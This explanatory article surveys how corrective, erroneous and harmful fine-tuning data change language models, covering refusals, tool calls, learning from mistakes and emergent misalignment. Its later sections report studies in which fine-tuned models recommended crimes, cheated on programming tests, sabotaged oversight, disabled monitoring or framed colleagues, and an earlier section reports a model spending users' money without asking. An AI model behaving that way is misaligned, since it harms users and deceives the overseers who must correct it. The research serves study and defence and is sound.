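|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 213 | 7 |
| With stock refusals | 374 | 230 | 37 |
| Stock refusals removed | 0 | 180 | 24 |
| Same, plus missing tools | 0 | 180 | 42 |
| Same, plus 1,500 near misses | 0 | 215 | 64 |

In 255 of the 374 failures, the model said it had no access to the tool it had just received. Tests on tasks like those in the training data did not reveal the problem, since the model completed 99% of them. Filtering restored the tool calls but also removed the examples that had taught the model to refrain from calling tools.

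Examples with missing tools didn't help, because a plausible tool was always present in the test. The near misses, which replaced a tenth of the public examples, restored the model's original caution without suppressing necessary calls. But the model also became more likely to spend a user's money without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the contrast between calling and declining taught the model to choose more sharply between the two, but made it less likely to ask for confirmation before a call.

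### The share at which harm begins

The experiments that varied the dose place the harm at quite different shares.

| Habit | Share with a clear gain | Where the harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining in maths | 10%, or 30% in the smallest model | Small losses at 10%, about 10 points in two models at 50% |
| Abstaining about people | Gain rises with the share | Fewer right answers than the original model above about 44% |
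| Leaving tools unused | Best balance near 10% | Necessary calls get worse as the share rises |
| Disagreeing | Not measured | Not measured |

The trade-off found with refusals therefore recurs, but the safe share of corrective examples for one behaviour is a poor guide to the safe share for another. Part of the variation comes from the baseline used to measure harm. Oh and colleagues measure it against the model's score before training. Compared with training on no unanswerable questions, their model was already losing correct answers at lower shares. The share at which harm begins also depends on the reward, the wording of the examples and the size of the model.

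Pairing an example where abstaining, disagreeing or leaving a tool unused is right with one where it is wrong should help, because the model then has to learn what distinguishes them. The results on disagreement support this in most cases, as do the results on near misses, which were mixed with thousands of examples in which a tool did fit. But neither experiment varied the proportion of corrective examples, so they show less harm at one proportion but not how much pairing changes the proportion at which harm begins.

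The dose experiments with maths and tools contain few pairs of an original example and its altered version. Shi and colleagues replaced each solvable problem with its unanswerable version, so the model never saw both. Lin and colleagues drew their 10,000 examples from a much larger pool. With altered requests at a 10% share, the 9,000 ordinary calls would include the originals of only about 15% of them. The closest evidence to a dose curve for pairs still comes from refusals, where adding one harmless look-alike for each safety example cut over-refusal by nearly 90%.

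## Training on mistakes: marked errors, corrected errors and penalised outputs

Most corrective examples so far show the model a correct response, such as a refusal or the true label of a counterexample. Negative examples contain a wrong one, like the retailer's draft reply that promises 90 days for returns when the limit is 30. Training on that draft could teach the assistant to avoid the mistake or to repeat it, depending on what the loss trains the model to predict.

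### Three losses

The ordinary loss on a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the reply. Training lowers this loss by making the reply more likely.

To mark an error, the developer adds a label to the prompt. With a right reply *y*⁺ and a wrong reply *y*⁻, the loss is

−log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*, "correct") − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*, "incorrect").

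The model learns to write both replies. When the retailer uses the model, it adds "correct" to every prompt and hopes that the model will make the mistakes only when given the other label.

A corrected error sits inside the reply, as in "You have 90 days. Sorry, that's wrong, you have 30." If *h* is the text so far, *e* the wrong step, *b* the words that withdraw it and *c* the right step, the loss is

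−log *p*(*e* | *h*) − log *p*(*b* | *h*, *e*) − log *p*(*c* | *h*, *e*, *b*).

Training on a corrected error teaches the model to make the mistake as well as to withdraw and repair it. A developer can mask the error, which means leaving the wrong step in the text the model reads but excluding it from the loss. The model then still learns what to write after a mistake, which it couldn't learn from correct steps alone.

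A penalty pushes the wrong reply's probability down:

−log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) + λ log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model doesn't learn to write *y*⁻ under any label, but this loss has dangers of its own.

### Inserted errors in school arithmetic

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed data on how the rate of corrected errors in training affects a model. The researchers trained language models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Each step of a solution defines one quantity, and the usual mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. At the start of each step, the researchers inserted such a mistake with a fixed probability, followed by a marker that means "go back". They could insert several in a row, so a rate of 0.5 gives an average of one mistake per step.

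The table shows average accuracy over all the tests and accuracy on one of the hardest, where problems needed 23 operations. Problems in training needed at most 15.

| Rate of inserted errors | All tests | All tests, errors masked | Hard test | Hard test, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | – | 78.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
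| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | – | 90.2% | – |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 94.5% | 93.2% |

Accuracy rose up to the highest error rate, even though every model trained on the same number of tokens and those trained on more errors saw fewer problems. Masking made little difference on average.

The models rarely made the mistakes they had seen. At an error rate of 0.2 without masking, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Ye and colleagues point out that the errors are spread over many possibilities. If a step has two valid continuations and eight invalid ones, an error rate of 0.5 gives each valid one a probability of 25% and each invalid one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will still pick a valid one. However, the models went back two to four times per problem at a rate of 0.5, and masking reduced this.

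Real datasets seldom contain perfect errors, so the researchers also tried a crude substitute, copying the opening of a later step into an earlier position and marking it as a mistake. Average accuracy rose to 95.5% at a rate of 0.1, was 95.1% at 0.2 and fell to 74.6% at 0.5. Accuracy still fell to 73.1% with masking, so learning to produce the errors can't have been the main cause. More likely, some of the copied steps were valid in their new positions, and the models learned to retract correct steps.

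These were pretraining experiments, and fine-tuning was much less successful. Ye and colleagues took a model that had seen only error-free solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA on data with an error rate of 0.2. The version with the fewest added parameters lowered average accuracy from 91.8% to 85.2%, or to 90.5% with masking. The best LoRA version reached only 92.9%, compared with 96.2% for a model that had seen the errors in pretraining. Training all the parameters raised accuracy to 96.9%, but used as many tokens as the original pretraining.

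Mistakes were harder to repair than to detect. A detector that read the internal states of the model trained on error-free data recognised mistakes with 99% accuracy, but letting the model retry whenever the detector flagged a mistake raised accuracy on one hard test only from 78% to about 80%. A model that already revises its own reasoning may need less training than this, though the experiment didn't include one.

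### Robots that learn to recover

Robot training has a similar problem, because people usually demonstrate tasks without mistakes. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a robot dataset. A robot trained on demonstrations without mistakes has few examples of how to recover from its own, such as dropping a shirt it was hanging up.

Hu and colleagues separate recovery from correction. When failure looks imminent, a human operator takes over, moves the robot back to a familiar position (recovery) and then completes the current part of the task (correction). The robot trains on the operator's movements, which has much the same effect as masking the error. Recovery should also be easier to learn than correction, because the robot can return to any of many positions, while completing the task requires a specific result, such as a shirt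 on a hanger. Recovery also lets the robot try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of success within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. On three real tasks and one simulated task, the method outperformed the previous best with a tenth of the data.

The useful proportion of recovery examples depends on how often the robot fails. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that a simulated robot's success rate at turning on a radio rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75% with scripted recovery data. For another task, the developers drew 5% of the training samples from human recoveries. They concluded that such data probably help undertrained models most, because the main model closed most of the gap without them after further training.

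Recoveries also work better when they target the robot's own failures. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), recovery data made up half the training mixture by length and helped more than a similar amount of extra successful demonstrations that didn't target failures.

Robots can overcorrect too. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares reactive corrections with proactive ones, where the human steps in before the mistake. In 120 successful episodes of each kind, robots trained on reactive corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, while those trained on proactive ones made 21. *EgoRecovery* (2026) addresses overcorrection more directly by training a separate gate to control when recovery affects the robot's actions. The gated version recovered better than one without the gate.

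### Failed attempts with a label

The fullest measurements of training on marked errors come from agents that solve maths problems with a calculator. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on attempts by GPT-3.5. Each prompt asked for a correct or an incorrect solution, depending on which kind of attempt followed. The training sets combined 2,000 or 5,000 successful attempts with up to 12,000 failed ones.

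Average accuracy on four maths tests rose with the number of failures in the mixture and levelled off at about 11,000, when failures made up 85% of the smaller mixture and 69% of the larger. The table shows the results with 10,000 failures. The figures for unlabelled failures come from an earlier version of *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| Training data | 2,000 successes | 5,000 successes |
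|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 55.9% | 64.2% |
| Plus failures without a label | 63.4% | 65.0% |
| Plus labelled failures | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| Plus labelled failures from a weaker model | 52.7% | 58.0% |

With 2,000 successes, most of the gain came from the failed attempts themselves, and the label added about a point. Adding 10,000 failures also made training six times as long, which could account for some of the gain. But the weaker model's failures lengthened training just as much and lowered accuracy, so length alone can't explain the gain. A failed attempt by a good model probably contains a lot of sound reasoning.

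The agents did pick up some of the mistakes. Incorrect tool calls rose from 3.6% after training on successes to 10.5% with unlabelled failures, and labelling the failures cut this to 7.9%. Accuracy still rose because better planning outweighed the extra calculator errors.

The wording of the label hardly mattered. In the 2024 version, random strings worked as well as "correct" and "incorrect", and so did swapping the two words. The model needs only some way to tell the groups apart. Finer labels can increase the number of failures worth including. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several searches, 500 failures alongside 500 successes gave the best result with a single failure label, and 1,000 failures did worse. When Wang and colleagues gave bad failures and near successes different labels, accuracy was still rising at 1,000 failures.

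A label works because training ties it to a kind of answer. Without that training, telling a model that an attempt failed can make it more likely to repeat the attempt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, put failed tool calls and their error messages into the prompts of six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The probability of repeating the failed call, relative to a fixed set of alternatives, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Describing the failure instead of quoting the call removed 76% of the effect. Small models evidently copy what is in their prompts, so they can repeat a mistake left there even without any training on it.

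### Wrong reasoning without a label

Unlabelled failures also have a surprisingly large benefit in newer models. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected Qwen3-8B's reasoning on maths problems and sorted it by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned other models on right solutions, wrong solutions or a mixture, using the ordinary loss in every case. The general tests cover knowledge and reasoning outside maths.

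| Model | Maths: right only | Maths: mixed | Maths: wrong only | General: right only | General: mixed | General: wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 52.7% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 67.4% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 71.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 22.2% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.5% | 51.1% |

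Training on a mixture of right and wrong solutions brought nearly all the improvement on general tests, and training on wrong solutions alone added little or nothing more. For Llama, part of the benefit was less forgetting. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU was 66.5% before training, 42.0% after training on right solutions and 62.1% after training on wrong ones.

The maths results are only weak evidence that errors are good training data. When Tian and colleagues had another model classify the mistakes in the maths set, it put 71% under "Evaluation System" and only 5% under logical errors, so much of the reasoning may have been sound. They repeated the experiment with solutions to MMLU questions, where 47% of the wrong solutions had logical errors. Training on wrong solutions then beat training on right ones by only one or two points on tests from other fields, and did worse on the general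 tests.

Training on wrong solutions also made the models less certain of each next word. The entropy of their reasoning, a measure of how widely they spread probability over possible words, was about 36% higher than after training on correct solutions. The models also wrote "maybe" and "wait" more often. Tian and colleagues think this variety is what helps on unfamiliar tests. They propose giving more weight to examples whose loss falls slowly, which early in training tend to be the wrong solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the mixture's maths score to 55.2% and its general score to 67.3%.

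### Where the probability goes after a penalty

A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so penalising one answer shifts probability to others. Suppose the model gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. One training step against an answer with probability *p* lowers its score in proportion to 1 − *p* and raises each other answer's score in proportion to that other answer's probability. The table shows the results for the return period, with the same step size in both cases.

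| Answer | Before | After penalising "90 days" | After penalising "60 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days (wrong) | 50% | 19% | 64% |
| 30 days (right) | 30% | 55% | 26% |
| 14 days (wrong) | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| 60 days (wrong) | 5% | 6% | 0.4% |

Penalising the most likely answer raises the probability of the right answer, but also of "14 days", which nobody endorsed. Penalising the unlikely answer "60 days" makes the assistant worse, because most of the probability taken from "60 days" goes to the answer that was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and finds that it grows stronger as the penalised answer becomes less likely.

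The penalty, log *p*, also has no lower limit. Its push on the wrong answer's score grows from 0.5 when *p* is 50% to 0.999 when *p* is 0.1%, whereas the ordinary loss stops pushing once the right answer is nearly certain. Training can therefore keep changing the parameters long after the model has stopped giving the wrong answer. Those parameters also produce every other reply, so pushing hard against one answer may damage another that shares most of its words, as "You have 60 days" does with "You have 30 days".

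Preference training limits this by comparing two answers. The loss in DPO, the method Shuieh and colleagues tested, depends on how much more likely the right answer has become relative to the wrong one since training began, and the gradient shrinks as that relative gain grows. But the relative gain also grows when both answers lose probability and the wrong one loses more. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports that the gradient often doesn't shrink enough for wrong answers that the model would never have given, so their contribution to it stays large and noisy.

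### Rewards without penalties, and penalties without rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training rewards the right ones and penalises the wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two effects separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each, and updated it on only the right attempts, only the wrong ones or both. GRPO is a standard method that uses both. The table shows how many test problems the model solved with one attempt, and how many it solved at least once in 256. A fall in the second figure means the model's answers have become less varied.

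| Training | MATH: 1 attempt | MATH: 256 attempts | AIME 2025: 1 attempt | AIME 2025: 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, right ones weighted 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Penalties alone taught the model about as much as rewards did and preserved its variety. Rewards alone cost it 5.7 points on MATH with 256 attempts, because they kept strengthening the solutions it had already found. (AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points there.)

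The squeezing effect didn't ruin this experiment, partly because the penalised attempts came from the model itself. The model rarely produces a very unlikely answer, so the average push against an answer with probability *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as *p* does. The training program also stopped pushing against a word once its probability had fallen by a fifth from its value when the model wrote the attempt.

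Researchers disagree about why these models' outputs become less varied. *SPS* (2026) attributes the loss to penalties on unlikely words, which shift probability towards words the model already favours. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to rewards, and their evidence is more direct: entropy stayed close to its original level under penalties alone but dropped quickly under rewards alone. However, they tested only two Qwen models, both already strong at maths. Performance also declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of penalties alone, but not when correct attempts were included at a tenth of their usual weight.

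### Why the best share differs

These shares measure different things, because an inserted error is one step, a failed attempt is a whole example, and a penalty has a weight. Even if they were measured in the same unit, the best share would differ between methods because their losses differ.

Each corrected error includes the right step, so adding more errors still gives the model right steps to imitate. The error rate becomes too high when one particular mistake is as likely as the right step. When mistakes are varied, as in the arithmetic problems, this happens only at a very high error rate. If the retailer's staff make only one common mistake, "90 days", and half the training replies open with it, the assistant will tend to open half its own replies that way and then apologise. Preventing this would require a lower error rate or masking.

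A labelled failure has its own context, so it doesn't directly contradict the successes. The model can learn from it what failures and successes have in common, such as how to read a question and plan a solution. Wang and colleagues found that this benefit shrank as the number of successes grew. Harm also spreads through shared habits, as it did with the bad tool calls. The best share therefore depends heavily on the source of the mistakes, and it ranged from 50% to 85% in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

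A penalty discourages one answer without showing the model which answer is right. In the return-period example, the penalty worked because "30 days" was already the model's second most likely answer. If "14 days" had been second, the same penalty would mostly have promoted another mistake. Heavy penalties therefore suit a model that already gives the right answer a reasonable probability, while a model with something new to learn needs more examples of right answers. When training penalises the model's own attempts, the number of penalties falls as the model improves, whereas a fixed file of wrong answers keeps supplying the same number.

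How close a wrong answer is to the right one also matters. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* reports a critical phase of training in which each extra negative example improved accuracy by up to ten times as much as an extra positive one, producing a sharp jump in the learning curve. Near misses contributed more than random errors. For this reason, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The retailer may therefore gain more from a few hundred drafts with a plausible error, such as "90 days", than from thousands with an irrelevant one, such as "purple".

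## How much good data offsets harmful data

The mistakes in the previous section came with a label, a correction or a penalty. Harmful examples often have none of these, because nobody has noticed them. Suppose some of the retailer's staff sold useless warranties by lying about the law, and 500 of their conversations are among the 10,000 dialogues. The retailer can't penalise dialogues it hasn't found, but it can add good examples and hope they outweigh the bad ones.

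A model trained on lies about warranties may also give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on wrong answers in seven other subjects, including health and law, also caused emergent misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not.

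### A harmful persona already in the model

During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer and character, including criminals and cranks. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character of this kind, because such a character would probably give bad advice. Strengthening the character lowers the training loss, but also makes the model more likely to recommend crimes such as robbing banks.

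To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into features that often match recognisable concepts. They picked the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

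The model could instead have learned to give bad advice only about cars. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that such a narrow solution exists, but they had to add a KL penalty to make a model learn it. The generally misaligned solution reached a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that researchers still dispute what causes emergent misalignment. For *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most of the models gave many different answers and often named the wrong developer. Tagade and colleagues conclude that harmful data breaks up the model's ordinary character rather than installing a coherent new one. Good data should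 help in either case, because the ordinary assistant predicts it better than a misaligned model does.

### Mixtures of good and bad answers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. When the incorrect answers were subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad answers, so even a 75% share of correct answers did not fully prevent it. With insecure code, misalignment appeared only once 75% of the answers were bad.

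Part of the gap between the subjects may arise because a weaker effect requires a higher proportion of harmful data before a test can detect it. Insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice even when the data included no good examples. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to how they generated the data and partly to the model's tendency to answer ordinary questions with code, which they did not count as misaligned.

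They also warn that 25% is not a lower limit, since other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data. Souly and colleagues, for example, needed only about 250 documents. Like other experiments with a fixed total, the 25% experiment can't separate the effect of the number of bad answers from the effect of their share.

### A rising signal beneath a flat curve

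The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples (300 of 6,000) were bad. The model trained on that mixture still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

A steady internal change can produce this pattern. In an invented example, the log-odds of a harmful answer start at −9 and rise by 0.1 for each percentage point of bad data.

| Share of bad data | Log-odds of a harmful answer | Harmful answers |
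|---|---|---|
| 0% | −9 | 0.01% |
| 5% | −8.5 | 0.02% |
| 25% | −6.5 | 0.15% |
| 50% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 75% | −1.5 | 18% |
| 100% | 1 | 73% |

With 5% bad data, the odds of a harmful answer have already risen by about 65%, but a test with 1,000 answers would probably find no harmful ones. The curve seems to have a threshold near 50%, although nothing inside the model changes abruptly there. The apparent threshold also depends on the question. For a question whose log-odds started at −5, 5% bad data would produce a harmful answer about 1% of the time.

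A score of 0% therefore doesn't show that the good data has cancelled the effect of the bad data. The model may have moved part of the way towards harmful behaviour, so that a little more bad data, or a question more likely to elicit it, is enough to make the behaviour appear.

However, a more active feature doesn't prove harm. Strongly amplifying the toxic persona feature makes a model misaligned, but a slight increase might never affect what it writes. Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives some reason to take small increases seriously. After they trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, the model scored 0% for misalignment, but the feature was more active than in a model trained without cheating, and GPT-4o showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

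### Contradictory conclusions from four subjects

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a broader version of the mixture experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct. For every subject except code, they tested obvious and subtle errors separately.

Their conclusions about mixtures with 10% to 25% wrong answers differ from one part of the paper to another.

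| Part of the paper | Performance in the subject | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Dramatic decline | No such effect |
| Results | Insignificant effect | Insignificant effect |
| Discussion | Steep decline | About ten times as many misaligned and dangerous answers |

Ouyang and colleagues' descriptions of their graphs agree best with the results section. Bad code had no effect on alignment at any share, and in the other subjects misalignment became noticeable only above 75% wrong answers. Performance in finance, health and law improved sharply between 10% and 25% *correct* answers and then levelled off. Confusing the share of correct answers with the share of wrong ones could explain some of the contradiction. They make this mistake at least once in the results section, writing that alignment holds up until "only 10% of training data is incorrect" when they evidently mean correct.

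Their warnings about small amounts of bad data also rest on a flawed comparison, because the point at 100% correct on their graphs is the original GPT-4o, which had no fine-tuning. When a model trained on 90% correct answers does worse than that, the cause could be the wrong answers or the fine-tuning itself. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers would have separated these two effects.

Ouyang and colleagues recommend at least 50% correct data, but they tested nothing between 25% and 50%, so the turning point could lie anywhere in that range. Their result for health also differs from Wang and colleagues' result, which showed misalignment at 25% wrong answers, possibly because Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word. In the invented example above, a harmful answer becomes the more likely one only at 90% bad data,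 but a test that samples answers would find some harmful ones at much lower percentages.

### The type of harmful data

A threshold that is accurate for one kind of harmful data may not apply to another. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models trained only on bad financial, medical or sports advice with models trained on the same advice mixed with ordinary conversations. The type of bad advice affected misalignment far more than mixing did, and mixing did not eliminate the misalignment.

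*Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* gives some reasons for such differences. Misalignment appeared more readily when the training prompts were structured like the test prompts, when the prompts left more room for a coherent harmful answer, and when the model had learned the harmful behaviour more reliably. For example, a question about chest pain leaves much more room for dangerous advice than a request to sort a list.

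*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some harmful examples contribute much more than others to emergent misalignment, and that the most influential ones vary from model to model. Two datasets with 25% bad advice can therefore cause quite different amounts of misalignment, and the same dataset can cause more in one model than in another.

Dilution can also hide what a model has learned. Minder and colleagues found that training on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these changes identified the broad purpose of the training for 30 of 33 models. The researchers then trained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts. Mixing in 4,000 ordinary pretraining texts was enough to weaken the activation changes considerably. The models' belief in the false facts weakened too, but much less in two of the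 three. This is a reason to check that an internal warning signal still works after dilution, although the experiment did not involve misalignment or the toxic persona feature.

### Mixing in general conversations

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not be able to inspect every dataset, but it can mix in its own data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They added harmless requests with helpful answers from WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset, to 5,400 harmful examples about code, law, medicine or security. They give the amount added as a percentage of the harmful data, so 5% means 270 added examples and 50% means 2,700, or a third of the mixture.

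They either drew the good examples at random or selected those that a misaligned model would predict badly. The selection worked as follows:

1. They deliberately trained several misaligned models on subjects other than the one in the test.
2. They measured the loss of these models, and of the original aligned model, on each good answer.
3. They ranked the answers by (average misaligned loss − aligned loss) / aligned loss, with a small constant added to the denominator.
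4. They removed refusals and used the highest-ranked answers that remained.

An answer with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 scores about 0.5, and one with losses of 2.4 and 2.0 scores about 0.2. The method therefore favours answers that are already likely under the aligned model.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, averaged over the four subjects.

| Good examples added | 7B: random | 7B: selected | 32B: random | 32B: selected |
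|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.8% | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| 1% (54) | 10.1% | 9.6% | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| 5% (270) | 2.2% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 20% (1,080) | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 50% (2,700) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The first 270 random examples removed 88% of the misalignment in the smaller model and 83% in the larger one. Further examples had a much smaller effect. At a 5% dose, selecting the examples roughly halved the misalignment that remained in the smaller model, but selection made little difference in the larger one until the dose reached 20%. Even with selected examples, the smaller model at 5% was still more misaligned than before fine-tuning, when it gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little.

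Removing refusals was important for the larger model. Refusals rank highly because misaligned models tend to comply with harmful requests. When Kaczér and colleagues left refusals in, adding 5% selected examples reduced misalignment only to 11.3%, a worse result than adding examples chosen at random.

### Effects on coherence and on the narrow task

Random examples made the smaller model less coherent. Without added data, 18% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, many of them because of the harmful fine-tuning. At a 20% dose, 30% were incoherent with random examples and 13% with selected examples. Random examples hardly changed the larger model's coherence.

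Reduced coherence can't explain much of the improvement. It can make a model look safer, because an answer must be coherent to count as misaligned. But the increase from 18% to 30% incoherent answers removed only about a seventh of the coherent ones, while misalignment fell to about a fifteenth of its original level.

The source of the answers seems to matter, as it did for replay. Kaczér and colleagues also had the original model answer the harmless requests. At a 5% dose, its answers reduced misalignment about as much as the dataset's answers did. But in the larger model, only 1.8% of responses were incoherent after training with the original model's answers, compared with 7.4% with the dataset's.

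The good data did not stop either model from learning the harmful task. In the smaller model, about 36% of answers within the fine-tuned subjects were misaligned, whether or not 5% good examples were mixed in. The retailer's assistant might stop recommending bank robbery but keep lying about warranties. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they wanted a defence that stops harm from spreading without blocking whatever the customer is trying to teach the model.

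Mixing in good data can still let models learn harmless tasks. In one test, the models had to learn arithmetic with the meanings of + and × swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, and fine-tuning with randomly chosen good data reached 29%. A KL penalty that kept the model close to its original predictions also reduced emergent misalignment substantially, but accuracy on the arithmetic task was 0%.

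### Why general data can work at a low dose

A 75% share of good health advice did not fully prevent misalignment in GPT-4o, yet 5% of general data removed most of it in the Qwen models. The models and tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, there is reason to expect general data to work better, because it separates two rules that good health advice doesn't.

| Good example added | "Give bad health advice" | "Be harmful everywhere" |
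|---|---|---|
| Good health advice | Wrong | Wrong |
| A helpful answer about gardening | No effect | Wrong |

A model fine-tuned on bad health advice could learn a narrow rule, to give bad advice about health, or a general one, to give bad advice about everything. Adding good health advice contradicts both rules, so it does little to favour the narrow one. Because it answers the same kind of prompt as the bad advice, the model tends to produce good and bad health advice in the proportions found in its data. A helpful answer about gardening contradicts only the general rule, so it favours the narrow one.

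A simple calculation shows why the dose can be small. Suppose the general rule lowers the loss on each harmful example by *a* more than the narrow rule does, but raises the loss on each good general example by *c*. If *p* is the share of good examples, the narrow rule has the lower average loss once

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *c*).

If *a* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.5, a 2% share of good examples is enough. If the developer selects good examples on which the harmful persona does worse, so that *c* is 1, 1% is enough. These numbers are invented, and training may not find the rule with the lowest loss. But the first part of the argument fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that removing general misalignment's advantage in loss is enough to offset the harmful data.

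The calculation also suggests that a weakness of this defence is that it teaches the model a rule with an exception. Dubiński and colleagues found this conditional misalignment after dilution.

### Answers about the model itself

General conversations may not be the most effective good data to add. Tagade and colleagues compared them with self-reports, a model's answers to questions about itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, a dataset that looks harmless but causes emergent misalignment, and varied the share of added data from 1% to 33%. They averaged four measures: errors on common misconceptions, harmful answers to open questions, willingness to disable monitoring and willingness to frame a colleague.

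Self-reports reduced this average more than general conversations did. They also did better than inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to behave badly to each training prompt so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction. Combining self-reports at a 33% share with inoculation prompting worked better than either alone. However, a 33% share requires adding one self-report for every two other examples, while inoculation prompting adds no examples.

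Self-reports have to come from an aligned model. When Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 only on self-reports from its misaligned version, it became slightly more misaligned than the version that wrote them.

The comparison of doses covers only one model and one harmful dataset, so the advantage may not hold for others. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1's descriptions of itself were still accurate, and methods based on self-knowledge worked less well. Good data may help most when it restores what the harmful data damaged.

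### Why studies of interleaving disagree

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary conversations had little effect, while Kaczér and colleagues removed most misalignment by adding 5%. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 conference paper, investigates disagreements of this kind using the same two sizes of Qwen model as Kaczér and colleagues. It found that no single property of the added data explained the disagreements.

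Much of the disagreement came from the test. The standard benchmark uses short prompts, and making them longer substantially changed the measured misalignment in models of both sizes. This may be because the added data prevents misalignment mainly on prompts that resemble it, in which case a test with prompts of one length could miss failures at another. An amount of corrective data that looks sufficient on one-line questions would then need checking on the long, detailed messages that customers often send.

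The paper also identifies a region in the models' activations that predicts whether a set of good data will work. Each example's activations give it a position inside the model, and examples that seem similar to a person may lie far apart. When the researchers reformulated harmless data to fall within this region, the data substantially reduced misalignment in both models. The wording of good data can therefore matter as well as its content and quantity, and the number of examples is a poor measure of the dose if most of them fall outside the region.

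Reply length can distort estimates of how much good data offsets harmful data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, but differences in reply length explained most of this effect. Once the researchers matched reply lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Experimenters comparing two kinds of good data should therefore match reply lengths.

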